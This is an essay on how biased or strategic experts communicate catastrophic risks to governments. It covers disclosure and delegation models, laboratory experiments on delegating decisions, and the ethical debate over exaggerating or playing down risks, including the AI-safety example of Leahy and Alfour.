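Suppose the operator of a chemical plant has tested the plant's annual risk of a major accident, and the result is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%. The operator wants the government to believe the risk is low. If the government assumed that silent operators had an average risk of 3%, operators with results of 1% or 2% would publish them. The remaining silent operators would have results of 3% to 5%, or 4% on average, so those with 3% would publish too. That would raise the average for the silent operators to 4.5%, so those with 4% would also publish. Only operators with 5% would have nothing to gain by publishing, so the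 government could infer that a silent operator's risk is 5%.

The argument requires the government to know that a test result exists. If half of all operators have never tested, some are silent because they have no result to publish. In equilibrium, operators with results of 1% to 3% publish them, and the government cannot tell those with 4% or 5%, who stay silent, from untested operators. It estimates the risk at a silent operator's plant at 3.4%, which is too low for plants with hidden results and slightly too high for the average untested plant.

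Untested operators face this problem because the government knows which way operators want to mislead it. If it thought a silent operator was equally likely to be hiding good news or bad, it would estimate 3%, which is right on average for one with no evidence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) makes this point about experts who may be uninformed and finds that revealing their bias can then hurt the decision-maker.

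A government could restore much of the pressure to publish by requiring operators to register every test before they run it, since a missing result would then be suspicious. But an operator who expected bad news could avoid testing, so the government might have to require the tests as well. Even then, experts who agree on every test result may still disagree about the probability those results imply for an unprecedented catastrophe.

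### Separating the people who imagine disasters from those who estimate them

An expert who both describes a catastrophe and estimates its probability can use a frightening story to support an inflated number. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing these jobs for AI disasters. One group writes detailed scenarios, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and release it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each scenario would happen and how much damage it would do. The writers can make a scenario as alarming as they like, and the underwriters can still decide that it will almost never happen. The process then repeats with new scenarios.

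Carpenter and colleagues take as their model a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers about imaginary attacks. One scenario described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind direction. But that exercise mainly asked insurers what they would lose if the attack happened. Estimating how often such attacks happen is harder, and gives an expert the most room to exaggerate.

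Dividing the work between scenario writers and underwriters prevents a writer from choosing the probability, but she still chooses the scenarios. Suppose she wants AI regulated and submits twenty versions of the same attack. If the underwriters give each version a 0.1% chance because they are reluctant to go lower, and somebody adds up their answers, the total is 2%. The underwriters may also have an interest in the result, since an insurer that sells cover against AI disasters could benefit from public alarm. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the two groups work independently, and they acknowledge that the loss estimates can't be checked without an actual catastrophe.

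## When is it better to let the biased expert decide?

A government that can't get an honest answer from its expert could let her make the decision, which economists call *delegation*. She then has no reason to misreport, because she doesn't need to convince anyone, but she will choose what she wants instead of what the government wants. Delegation is better when the government would lose less from her choice than from making its own decision on distorted advice.

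In the flood protection example, the government chooses a level between 0 and 1, and its adviser has a bias of 0.05. If she decides, she builds 0.05 more than the government would like, whatever her credence, so the government's expected squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. If the government decides on her advice, the expected squared error is at least 0.0159, because she can credibly convey only which of three ranges her credence falls in. The adviser also prefers to decide, since she then gets exactly the level she wants.

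Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating to a better-informed expert is better than asking for her advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the flood example, delegation is better whenever advice would convey any information. One of the two terms in Battaglini and colleagues' formula for the error from advice is b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the number of ranges. With two or more ranges, that term alone is at least b², which is the error from delegating.

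Once the expert's bias reaches 0.25, their advice conveys no information. Delegating to the expert is still better than deciding uninformed until the squared bias reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29.

### Adding a ceiling

The government can do better still by forbidding the highest levels of protection. Suppose it lets the expert choose anything up to c. She builds x + b until she reaches the ceiling, and c whenever her credence is above c − b. The government's expected error is

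b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

Raising the ceiling c changes the error at the rate b² − (1 − c)², so the best ceiling is 1 − b, which gives an error of b² − (4/3)b³. With a bias of 0.05, the ceiling is 0.95 and the error is about 0.0023. The expert builds 0.95 whenever her credence is above 0.90, which is what the government would choose if it knew only that her credence was between 0.90 and 1.

| Bias | Error with best advice | Error with full delegation | Best ceiling | Error with that ceiling |
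|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0156 | 0.875 | 0.0130 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.80 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

Ball and Gao (2023) trace the history of this result in *Benefiting from Bias*. Holmström introduced the problem of which decisions to permit the expert in 1977, and proved that in the uniform-quadratic case the best set is an unbroken range. In 1991 Melumad and Shibano allowed the bias to vary with the state, and found that if it varies enough, the decision-maker should permit only two decisions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out the best set under more general conditions in *Optimal delegation*, and showed that a single range is best when the two sides' preferences are aligned enough.

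These gains come from having many possible decisions. If the government can only build a barrier or not, and always follows its adviser's recommendation, letting her decide changes nothing. If it would ignore her because her average credence when she says "build" is below its threshold, letting her decide would make it worse off.

The government also has to leave her decision alone. If it removed the extra 0.05 from whatever she built, she would build more to compensate, returning the two to the exaggeration game. Dessein found that even a right to veto the expert's choice usually hurts the decision-maker unless the conflict is extreme. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) studied a decision-maker who faces a series of experts and finds it worthwhile to keep promises to them. They found that a ceiling on the expert's choice is again the best arrangement when the bias is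 small.

### When advice is better

The government may know something the expert doesn't. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) mentions this among the known exceptions to Dessein's result. Suppose the government has a confidential plan to move people into or out of the valley, which raises or lowers the protection it wants by 0.15, and the expert considers the two equally likely. If she decides, she can't account for the plan, and the government's error is 0.05² + 0.15², or 0.025. If the government takes her advice and then makes its own adjustment, the error is still 0.0159 (ignoring the limits at the ends of the scale). Telling her the plan may not help either, because the government would be tempted to offset her bias by understating how many people are moving in.

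Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, found that if the expert knows only part of what matters, letting her decide can be better or worse than only taking her advice, however close her preferences are to the decision-maker's.

Rush, Smirnov and Wait, in *Communication breakdown*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to an expert whose bias is uncertain and found that this uncertainty can also make keeping control the better choice. Suppose her bias is 0.25 but the government doesn't know in which direction. If she reports only "high" or "low", the government's error is 0.048, as in the earlier example of a hidden bias, while full delegation gives an error of 0.0625. But if the government lets her choose any value from 0.25 to 0.75, the error falls to 0.042, because the ceiling limits an expert who wants more protection and the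 floor one who wants less. So uncertainty about the direction of a bias is a reason to limit an expert's discretion on both sides, but not necessarily to keep the decision. The government still needs to know roughly how large the bias is to set the right limits.

*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds a different exception. For some degrees of disagreement, a minister does better by having a senior official with the opposite bias filter a junior official's advice than by delegating.

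### Experts who have to investigate

An expert may need a reason to investigate. In Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2011), *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, she learns by running tests, each with probability x of giving an alarming result. Suppose each test lowers her payoff by 0.0035, on the same scale as the squared errors, and her bias is 0.05. If she will make the decision, she runs five tests. The government's expected squared error is then 1/42 from what she still doesn't know plus 0.0025 from her bias, or 0.0263.

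If the government keeps the decision, it can threaten to ignore the expert unless she runs seven tests. The threat is credible because ignoring an adviser is always an equilibrium. She would rather run seven tests than have no influence, so she runs them, and the error falls to 1/54, or 0.0185. She also reports the results honestly. After seven tests, her possible estimates are 0.11 apart, so claiming one extra alarming result would get her much more protection than the additional 0.05 she wants.

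The advantage of advice over delegation shrinks as tests become cheaper, because an expert who decides will learn almost everything anyway. It also shrinks if the government can't see how many tests she ran, and Argenziano and colleagues find that delegation is then best in more cases. They cite work by Thordal-Le Quement on a decision-maker who chooses whether to delegate after seeing how much the expert has learned. This timing gives the expert another reason to investigate.

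When the decision-maker keeps the decision, this can affect what the expert studies as well as how much. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who will decide finds out which action is best for her. If she only advises, the decision-maker would discount advice based on that information, so some advisory arrangements lead her to collect information that is equally useful to both of them.

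A government that delegates can still push the expert to investigate by banning the choices she would make if she didn't. If she learns nothing, her favourite level of protection is 0.55, while the government's is 0.50. Suppose it bans everything between 0.50 and 0.60. An expert who has learned nothing then likes 0.50 and 0.60 equally, and the government only has to persuade her to choose 0.50. The ban does the government little harm but leaves her worse off if she learns nothing. Ball and Gao prove that for a range of research costs, a decision-maker would for this reason choose an expert with a small bias over one with none.

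### Do people delegate when they should?

In laboratory experiments, people often keep control even when they would earn more by giving it up. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had pairs of participants in Zurich, each made up of a principal and an agent, choose among hidden cards. One card was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and most were worthless. Each person could pay for a better chance of seeing all the cards. Whoever had authority then heard the other's recommendation and picked a card. The principal started with authority and could hand it to the agent before the search, which would make the agent search harder.

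| Principal's payoff from the agent's favourite card (her own favourite paid 40) | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points (two versions) | 0% | 13.9% and 16.3% |
| 35 points (two versions) | 100% | 35.5% and 42.7% |

In the two versions where delegating should have raised principals' earnings, those who delegated earned about 30% and 45% more than those who didn't. Misjudging the agent doesn't explain the reluctance to delegate. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search. From the answers, they calculated that 68% of decisions to keep authority in one version, and 92% in the other, came from principals who should have expected to earn more by delegating. In a longer experiment with stronger incentives to delegate, principals still did so only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 of 50 rounds.

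Principals seemed to dislike being overruled. Those who delegated were less likely to do so again if they had known the cards and been overruled than if they had known nothing, although the agent's card paid them the same in both cases. People without authority also lost motivation, and between 30% and 50% of them didn't search at all, although a little searching cost almost nothing. If a government keeps every decision, its experts may therefore be less diligent than the model with seven tests predicts.

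Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, tested the choice between advice and delegation more directly, with an agent who already knew the facts. Principals almost always kept control in a game where delegation was the worse option. They delegated significantly more often in a game where it was better, but some still kept control. Those principals seemed to expect agents to reveal more than a fully strategic agent would, and agents did reveal some information, much as Cai and Wang's senders had.

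In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment with 466 participants in Amsterdam, a worker knew which of three projects was best. The manager could either choose after hearing from the worker or delegate the choice, and a manager who delegated could also rule out some projects. The chance that their interests conflicted was 25%, 40% or 60%. Managers delegated 37%, 35% and 29% of the time, respectively, which isn't a clear trend. But when they delegated, they left all three projects open in about four fifths of cases at the lowest chance of conflict and almost never at the highest.

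Keeping control was a reasonable choice in this experiment. In earlier rounds, where Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof imposed one arrangement or the other, managers gained significantly more from advice than from delegation when the chance of conflict was 40%, and about the same at 25% and 60%. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and hid it when their interests conflicted.

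So the Zurich participants earned less because they were reluctant to delegate, while in the other two experiments some of the reluctance was sensible, because the advice was better than theory predicts. It is hard to say which result applies to governments. A minister has more pride at stake than a student playing for a few francs, but may also want someone else to blame if a decision goes wrong.

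### Stopping and permitting

The calculations so far treat a mistake as a loss that the government suffers once and can measure. If a decision can't be reversed, a government that delegates it also gives up the chance to wait for better evidence.

Suppose a laboratory wants to run an experiment that has a 2% chance of being unsafe, and a study due next year will show whether it is. An unsafe experiment would cause 100 million euros of damage, and waiting for the study would cost 1 million. The government would wait, because going ahead now has an expected loss of 2 million. A regulator who values the research three times as highly would count the delay as 3 million and go ahead. But if the laboratory could stop an unsafe experiment next year with only 10 million of damage done, the expected loss would fall to 0.2 million, and the government would go ahead too. Delegating to the same regulator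 therefore costs the government nothing when the decision is reversible and 1 million when it isn't.

There is an argument for letting an agency halt a dangerous activity but not license one, because the government can lift an unnecessary halt, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus.

An agency with the power to halt work may still use it too often. Suppose the agency would close a laboratory at a credence of 5%, the government would do so at 10%, and every credence from 0 to 12% is equally likely. The government did best to ignore the flood adviser when the numbers were the same, and it shouldn't let this agency close laboratories permanently either. But it could let the agency impose a one-month pause while independent inspectors check the evidence, after which the government would decide. If inspectors can establish what the agency really believes, an agency with a credence of 7% gains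 only a month's closure, while one at 11% gets the laboratory shut. If ordering a pause is even slightly burdensome for the agency, that could then deter it from ordering one at 7%.

The pause is much less useful if the evidence won't change within a month, as it might not for an unprecedented catastrophe. An agency that could renew the pause indefinitely could close laboratories permanently, so the government would have to limit renewals. If several agencies could each order a halt, the most cautious one would decide, as happens when a government acts on the highest probability reported by any member of a panel.

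Ceilings are harder to set for extreme dangers. Suppose an expert knows how high the next flood will be and wants walls 0.2 metres higher than the government does. Floods that pass any given height exceed it by half a metre on average. A ceiling of 5 metres limits her whenever the flood will be higher than 4.8 metres. Those floods average 5.3 metres, so the ceiling is too low, and by the same calculation so is every other ceiling. If her bias were 0.7 metres, every ceiling would be too high. The right limit therefore depends on how much worse the next disaster could be than the last, which the government may know even less about than her bias.

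### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

An expert who is given the decision makes a value judgment as well as a factual one. In the original flood example, the adviser's threshold was lower than the government's only because she counted the loss from a flood double. She knows more about rivers, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much a town should pay to prevent drownings. One can object that this is a political question, and that voters should be able to remove whoever answers it. The error of b² doesn't account for this objection, which would apply even to an expert who shared the government's values.

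Parliament could decide the values itself and leave only the facts to the agency, by requiring a barrier by law whenever the agency puts the probability of a flood at 10% or more. But an agency that thinks a 7% probability justifies a barrier can then report 10%, just as an adviser could. Parliament keeps the value judgment only if somebody can check the agency's estimates.

Defenders of delegation can reply that an elected parliament may choose to give power away, and may have good reasons to give it to someone with different priorities. Ball and Gao mention Rogoff's 1985 finding that a government can benefit from a central banker who cares more about stabilising inflation than the government does, because it can't trust itself to stick to its own policy. A government that expects to cut flood spending before every election might similarly want an agency more cautious than itself.

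Voters could accept this if they can take the power back, but an agency that expects parliament to overrule unpopular decisions has a reason to exaggerate the danger when it defends them. Parliament could instead promise to review the agency's powers every five years and leave individual decisions alone. That would suit decisions about river walls, where a bad choice costs money that a later parliament can stop spending. But the review would come too late if one of the agency's decisions had already allowed a catastrophe.

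## Is it ever right to exaggerate or play down a catastrophic risk to influence policy?

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider made a much-quoted remark about "scary scenarios" while describing what he called a "double ethical bind". Scientists owe the public the whole truth, but they also need public support to prevent a disaster, and the media coverage that wins support leaves little room for doubts. He said no formula could resolve this conflict.

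In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted the climate scientist Stephen Schneider in a physics newsletter as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", words Schneider had never used. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about interviews too short to cover either all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He recommended choosing metaphors that conveyed both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with articles and books that gave the details. He also urged scientists to tell audiences that "what to do" is a value choice, while "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions.

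A flood adviser who puts the chance of a flood at 7% could influence the government by saying 10%, which is called shading. She could also say 7% and then talk only about flooded streets. Or she could change how much evidence she needs before she speaks, warning as soon as one river gauge looks odd or waiting until five do. Neither talking only about flooded streets nor waiting for more gauges involves a false statement, but either can mislead a government that assumes she has told it everything important.

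### The case for exaggerating

The simplest argument for stating a false probability is that it could save many lives. For example, an expert might think there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people, and that a vaccine programme would halve the deaths. The programme would then save 500,000 lives on average. If the government acts only on risks of 2% or more, she can get the programme by overstating the risk by one percentage point, which seems a small wrong compared with the lives saved.

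An expert may also think that reporting her true estimate would mislead officials. If she puts the risk at 1% and officials halve every estimate they hear, they will believe 0.5% if she reports honestly and 1% if she reports 2%.

Other experts may already be exaggerating. A government might divide 90 million euros between two equally dangerous diseases in proportion to the risk that each disease's expert reports. If one expert doubles her figure, her disease gets 60 million and the other 30 million. The second expert could restore the fair split by doubling her own figure.

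An economic model seemed to offer further support. In Hong and Zhao's *Information manipulation and climate agreements* (2014), countries decide whether to join a climate treaty, and too few join because each would rather benefit from the others' efforts. An international news organisation knows how bad the damage will be and has a reason to exaggerate it. If the damage is moderate, the exaggeration persuades more countries to join, and the world is better off.

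But the countries know they would hear alarming news in either case, so they learn nothing from it when the damage is severe. Suppose 20 countries would join if they knew the damage was moderate, 60 if they knew it was severe, and 40 if they couldn't tell. Constant alarm then gains 20 members when the damage is moderate and loses 20 when it is severe, which is when members matter most. If 55 would join when they couldn't tell, constant alarm would gain 35 members in the moderate case and lose only 5 in the severe one. Hong and Zhao found that the overall effect could be positive or negative.

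Townhall, an American magazine, covered the paper under a headline saying that academics had "proved" it was fine to lie about climate change. Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Media bias and the climate issue*, denied this and complained that such articles ignored that the model was about the media, not scientists. The economist Jayson Lusk raised a more careful objection in *Information manipulation a good idea?*, asking how anyone could know that an exaggeration would produce the right amount of action, and what would happen when people found out. In a reply that Lusk published in *Information manipulation revisited*, Hong and Zhao said they were explaining why the media exaggerate, and that their model already included the loss of credibility.

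That is a fair account of their results, though their conclusion had encouraged the misreading by listing "information manipulation" with taxes and quotas as a remedy for free riding. Lusk's question about the right amount also remains a problem, because anyone applying the model would need to know how bad the damage will be and how many countries each degree of alarm would bring in.

*Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) models a climate panel that wants the best outcome for the world. The panel can't invent findings, because others would check them, but it can withhold them. When the panel might not know the truth, it sometimes withholds evidence that the damage is low. The better informed it is known to be, the less it can withhold, because countries draw conclusions from its silence.

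### The case for playing down

Officials sometimes understate a danger because they expect people to panic. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, but had no good evidence for this. Moore argues that experts often don't trust the public, and that this matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts.

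Some evidence suggests that even cautious announcements cause worry. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* reports two experiments on electromagnetic fields. In the first, people who read about precautions felt more threatened than people who didn't. In the second, they had less trust in how well their health was being protected. But feeling threatened isn't panic, and some worry is appropriate if the danger is real. People need to know about a danger to prepare for it, whether by settling their affairs before they die or by moving hospital beds upstairs before a flood.

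Experts may also play down a danger so that people in power keep listening to them. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, accuse much of the AI safety community of doing this. They say many people told them privately that work towards artificial general intelligence should stop, but publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, under which companies keep building more powerful models while promising safeguards. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people feared that nobody would take them seriously if they asked for more.

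Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They say people have often told them that this is a minority view. They think those who keep quiet make it harder for others to speak. They want everybody to say what they really believe about serious matters, even if it loses them influence, and they expect candour to achieve more if many people are candid together. Their evidence is a set of private conversations with people they mostly don't name, so it is hard to tell how common the behaviour was.

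One commenter replied that hiding a belief may be misleading but isn't what people usually mean by a lie. He also thought the post wrongly implied that campaigning for a second-best policy is dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour says she became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. She still agreed that hiding beliefs makes it harder for others to be honest.

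A follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, describes a critic who argued that leaving something out can't be lying, because witnesses in court swear separately to tell "the whole truth". Schneider had used the same oath to argue that scientists must include their doubts.

The harm depends on what the listener ends up believing. A researcher can honestly tell a minister that she would prefer a complete stop but will support a weaker law in the meantime. If she praises the law and lets him conclude that she thinks it is enough, she has misled him about the danger.

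Playing down a risk may also defeat its own purpose. Suppose a minister listens only to people he considers moderate, and a researcher who believes the risk is 20% gets a meeting by saying it is 4%. In the meeting, she can argue only for precautions that a 4% risk would justify. If she then says 20%, he will wonder which figure she made up.

### What false alarms do to trust

The most common practical argument against exaggeration is that people stop listening. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, came close to testing this directly. They recruited 2,000 people in Britain to play ten imaginary seasons. Each season, participants received 500 points and a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and then stated how much they would pay for protection.

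For the first nine seasons, a third of the participants saw accurate forecasts. Another third saw forecasts that usually overstated low risks, for example by showing a 15% risk as 60%. The rest saw forecasts that usually understated high risks. In the tenth season, all participants saw accurate forecasts.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
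|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Mostly overstated | 305 | 170 |
| Mostly understated | 349 | 202 |

Exaggeration reduced the response to a later warning by only about 8%, even though almost half of the seasons had brought a false alarm. Understatement led people to spend more on protection even when a later forecast was reassuring. People who had seen exaggerated or understated forecasts trusted the forecasts less than those who had seen accurate ones.

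In another experiment, described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt roads before possible frost. Some received advice that recommended salting in 45 cases and was wrong in 29 of them. Others received more cautious advice, which recommended salting in 56 cases and was wrong in 38. The second group was less likely to follow its advice, though the effect was again modest.

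Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report that about 74% of American tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. They interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, though a county's actual rate of false alarms didn't predict how many its residents thought there had been. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested for the effect in casualty records from 1986 onwards, and Trainor and colleagues cite their work as evidence that tornadoes hurt more people where false alarms are common. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between actual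 false alarms and protective action in the southeastern United States, and concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

If an exaggeration reduced the benefit of every later warning by 8%, it would still do more good than harm unless those warnings were together worth more than about 13 times what it gained. An expert trying to prevent human extinction might accept that trade, so the evidence on false alarms doesn't show that she would be wrong to exaggerate.

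However, these studies measured reactions to forecasts that turned out wrong, and a discovered lie could do more damage. People can forgive an honest mistake about the weather, especially if the forecaster told them she might be wrong. They have less reason to forgive an expert who knew the risk was lower than she said. The eruption literature suggests that people judge warnings by more than the outcome. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano, which many later considered justified although no major eruption followed, with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn people before the Nevado del Ruiz disaster in Colombia.

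An expert may decide that a lie is worth risking her own credibility, but it may also damage her colleagues' credibility. In January 2015, forecasters predicted up to three feet of snow for New York City, which closed its roads and schools and then got less than one foot. As *Communicating the Value and Values of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts, the radio host Rush Limbaugh used the mistake to mock climate models, which other scientists had built to answer other questions.

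### If nobody ever finds out

An expert who exaggerates a catastrophic risk may be unlikely to get caught, because no outcome will reveal their real estimate. Some objections to exaggerating apply even if nobody finds out.

One objection to exaggerating a risk is that the adviser takes a decision away from the people entitled to make it. The adviser who reported a 7% risk as 10% got the government to build a barrier it wouldn't have chosen, and the government never learned that it had a choice. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?*, on testing people without symptoms for Covid, makes a related argument about false positives. When officials ask people to isolate, telling them that they might not be infected respects their autonomy and makes it easier to ask them again.

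Another objection is that the expert may be wrong. The arithmetic in favour of the vaccine programme assumed that her 1% was correct. If the true figure is 0.1%, a colleague who hears "1%" can examine her reasoning and find the mistake, but one who hears "2%" is checking a number she never derived from the evidence. Exaggerators are also likely to have overestimated the danger. When ten experts study the same risk and make random errors, those who overestimate it most will feel the greatest need to alarm people. Exaggerating when one is worried enough therefore inflates the estimates that were already too high.

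The expert must also consider what happens if others follow her example. If both disease experts double their figures, each disease gets 45 million euros, the same as if both had been honest. But the government now believes both diseases are twice as dangerous as they are, and may take money from its hospitals to deal with them.

People who disagree with her about policy can use the same reasoning. A colleague might agree that the chance of the pandemic is 1% but think the vaccine programme would cause more deaths than it prevented, by drawing nurses away from other work. He may therefore say 0.1%. The government then hears 2% and 0.1%, and cannot tell that both experts believe the chance is 1%.

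The argument from discounting holds up best against these objections, because the expert is trying to give officials an accurate belief. But she has to know how much they discount. Suppose she thinks the risk is 1%. If half the officials halve her figure and half take it literally, saying 2% gives the first group an accurate belief but misleads the second. She could instead say 1% and explain why she thinks officials usually underreact to such figures. They may not believe her, but they may not believe any other figure she gives either.

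### Could science communication do without sincerity?

The philosopher Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open or honest. When people learn from a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, John says, they rely on the assumptions that its claims meet scientific standards and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Neither assumption concerns what any individual scientist privately thinks. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out this reasoning and rejects it.

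It seems acceptable for a spokesperson to announce a panel's conclusion even if she disagrees with it, and the same applies to probabilities. If the median of a panel's estimates is 5% and its chair believes the probability is 20%, she misleads nobody by reporting 5% as the panel's estimate, but she would mislead people by presenting it as her own.

John argues against openness on the grounds that many people have a naive picture of science. They may not realise, for example, that stubborn loyalty to a new theory can be useful because it keeps the theory alive until there is enough evidence to test it. If they see how scientists really work, they may stop trusting conclusions that deserve trust. *Lying increases trust in science* similarly argues that openness raises trust when the news is good but lowers it when the news is bad, so a scientist who wanted only to be trusted would hide bad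 news. The paper treats this as a problem and recommends teaching people that science is fallible.

Figdor instead thinks trust is fragile because people can now choose between many competing sources, and scientists can no longer count on their deference. She thinks openness is a way to earn trust back, as newspapers try to do when they explain how they verified a story.

John imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf but shouts that there is a pack, because the villagers wouldn't come for a single wolf. They come, and they now correctly believe that the sheep are in danger. John says the shepherd has "well-led" them. He argues that scientists might similarly give a falsely precise estimate of climate change if people would ignore an honest range.

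The example works because the villagers have only one thing to decide, and the shepherd knows that they should come. A government choosing how much to spend on a danger needs to know how large the danger is. There is also evidence against the assumption that people won't accept uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, with texts on topics such as climate change and immigration. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it somewhat more.

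John doesn't defend exaggeration in general. He proposes a rule against "wishful speaking", which is when scientists assert poorly established claims to achieve some further goal. His example, in *Science, truth and dictatorship*, is the Lysenko affair, in which Soviet biology served politics. The rule would forbid the flood adviser from saying 10% to get her barrier. Figdor replies that the shepherd also breaks the spirit of the rule, because he treats the villagers' beliefs as something to manipulate. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, which he classes as paternalism.

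### Can a report be free of values?

A defender of shading risk estimates might say that scientists' values affect their reports anyway. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

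Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can state probabilities and let others decide what to do, which is what the government wants from its flood adviser. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 7% accepts the hypothesis that it is 7%, and so must still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

In 2000 Heather Douglas pointed out that such judgments begin before anyone calculates a probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examining rat livers had to decide whether ambiguous slides showed tumours. The more doubtful slides they counted as tumours, the more dangerous dioxin looked. Philosophers call the chance of error in such decisions *inductive risk*.

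These arguments show that an expert can't avoid every value judgment, but they don't justify choosing a number for its effect on policy. A pathologist can adopt a cautious rule for doubtful slides, publish it, and follow it whatever the result. But if she reclassifies slides until the estimated risk passes the government's threshold, readers can no longer separate the evidence from her preferences.

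Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, suggests that experts can leave more of the judgment to the decision-maker by reporting the whole range of answers that the data allow, then showing how each extra assumption narrows it. If 800 of 1,000 surveyed laboratories reply and eight of those report a leak, an expert who says that 1% of laboratories had a leak is assuming that the other 200 had leaks at the same rate. Without any assumption about those 200, the figure could be between 0.8% and 20.8%. If she assumes that they had leaks at most five times as often as the others, the range shrinks to between 0.8% and 1.8%. A government that finds this assumption implausible can return to the wider range.

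The government then has to decide how to act on a range, which is also a value judgment. Suppose the adviser honestly reports that the chance of a flood is between 4% and 12%, and the barrier again costs 10 million euros and prevents a loss of 100 million. Without the barrier, the expected loss is between 4 million and 12 million, so a government that wanted to limit its worst expected loss would build. A government that wanted to limit its largest possible regret would not, because building would waste 6 million if the chance was 4%, while not building would cost only 2 million more than the barrier if it was 12%. An adviser who reported 10% instead of the range would have made this value judgment herself.

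Many scientists dislike reporting ranges, and Manski thinks their incentives explain why. Colleagues reward strong and novel findings, and the public rewards simple recommendations.

A range can also mislead if it leaves something out. In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014) discuss the 2007 IPCC report, whose sea-level projection left out rapid changes in the ice sheets. They consider honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process and clear statements of uncertainty important. They think some of these principles matter in themselves, while scientists can trade others off against each other. The published range of 18 to 59 centimetres was precise, but readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. A projection of at least 18 centimetres would have been less precise but would have made that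 mistake less likely.
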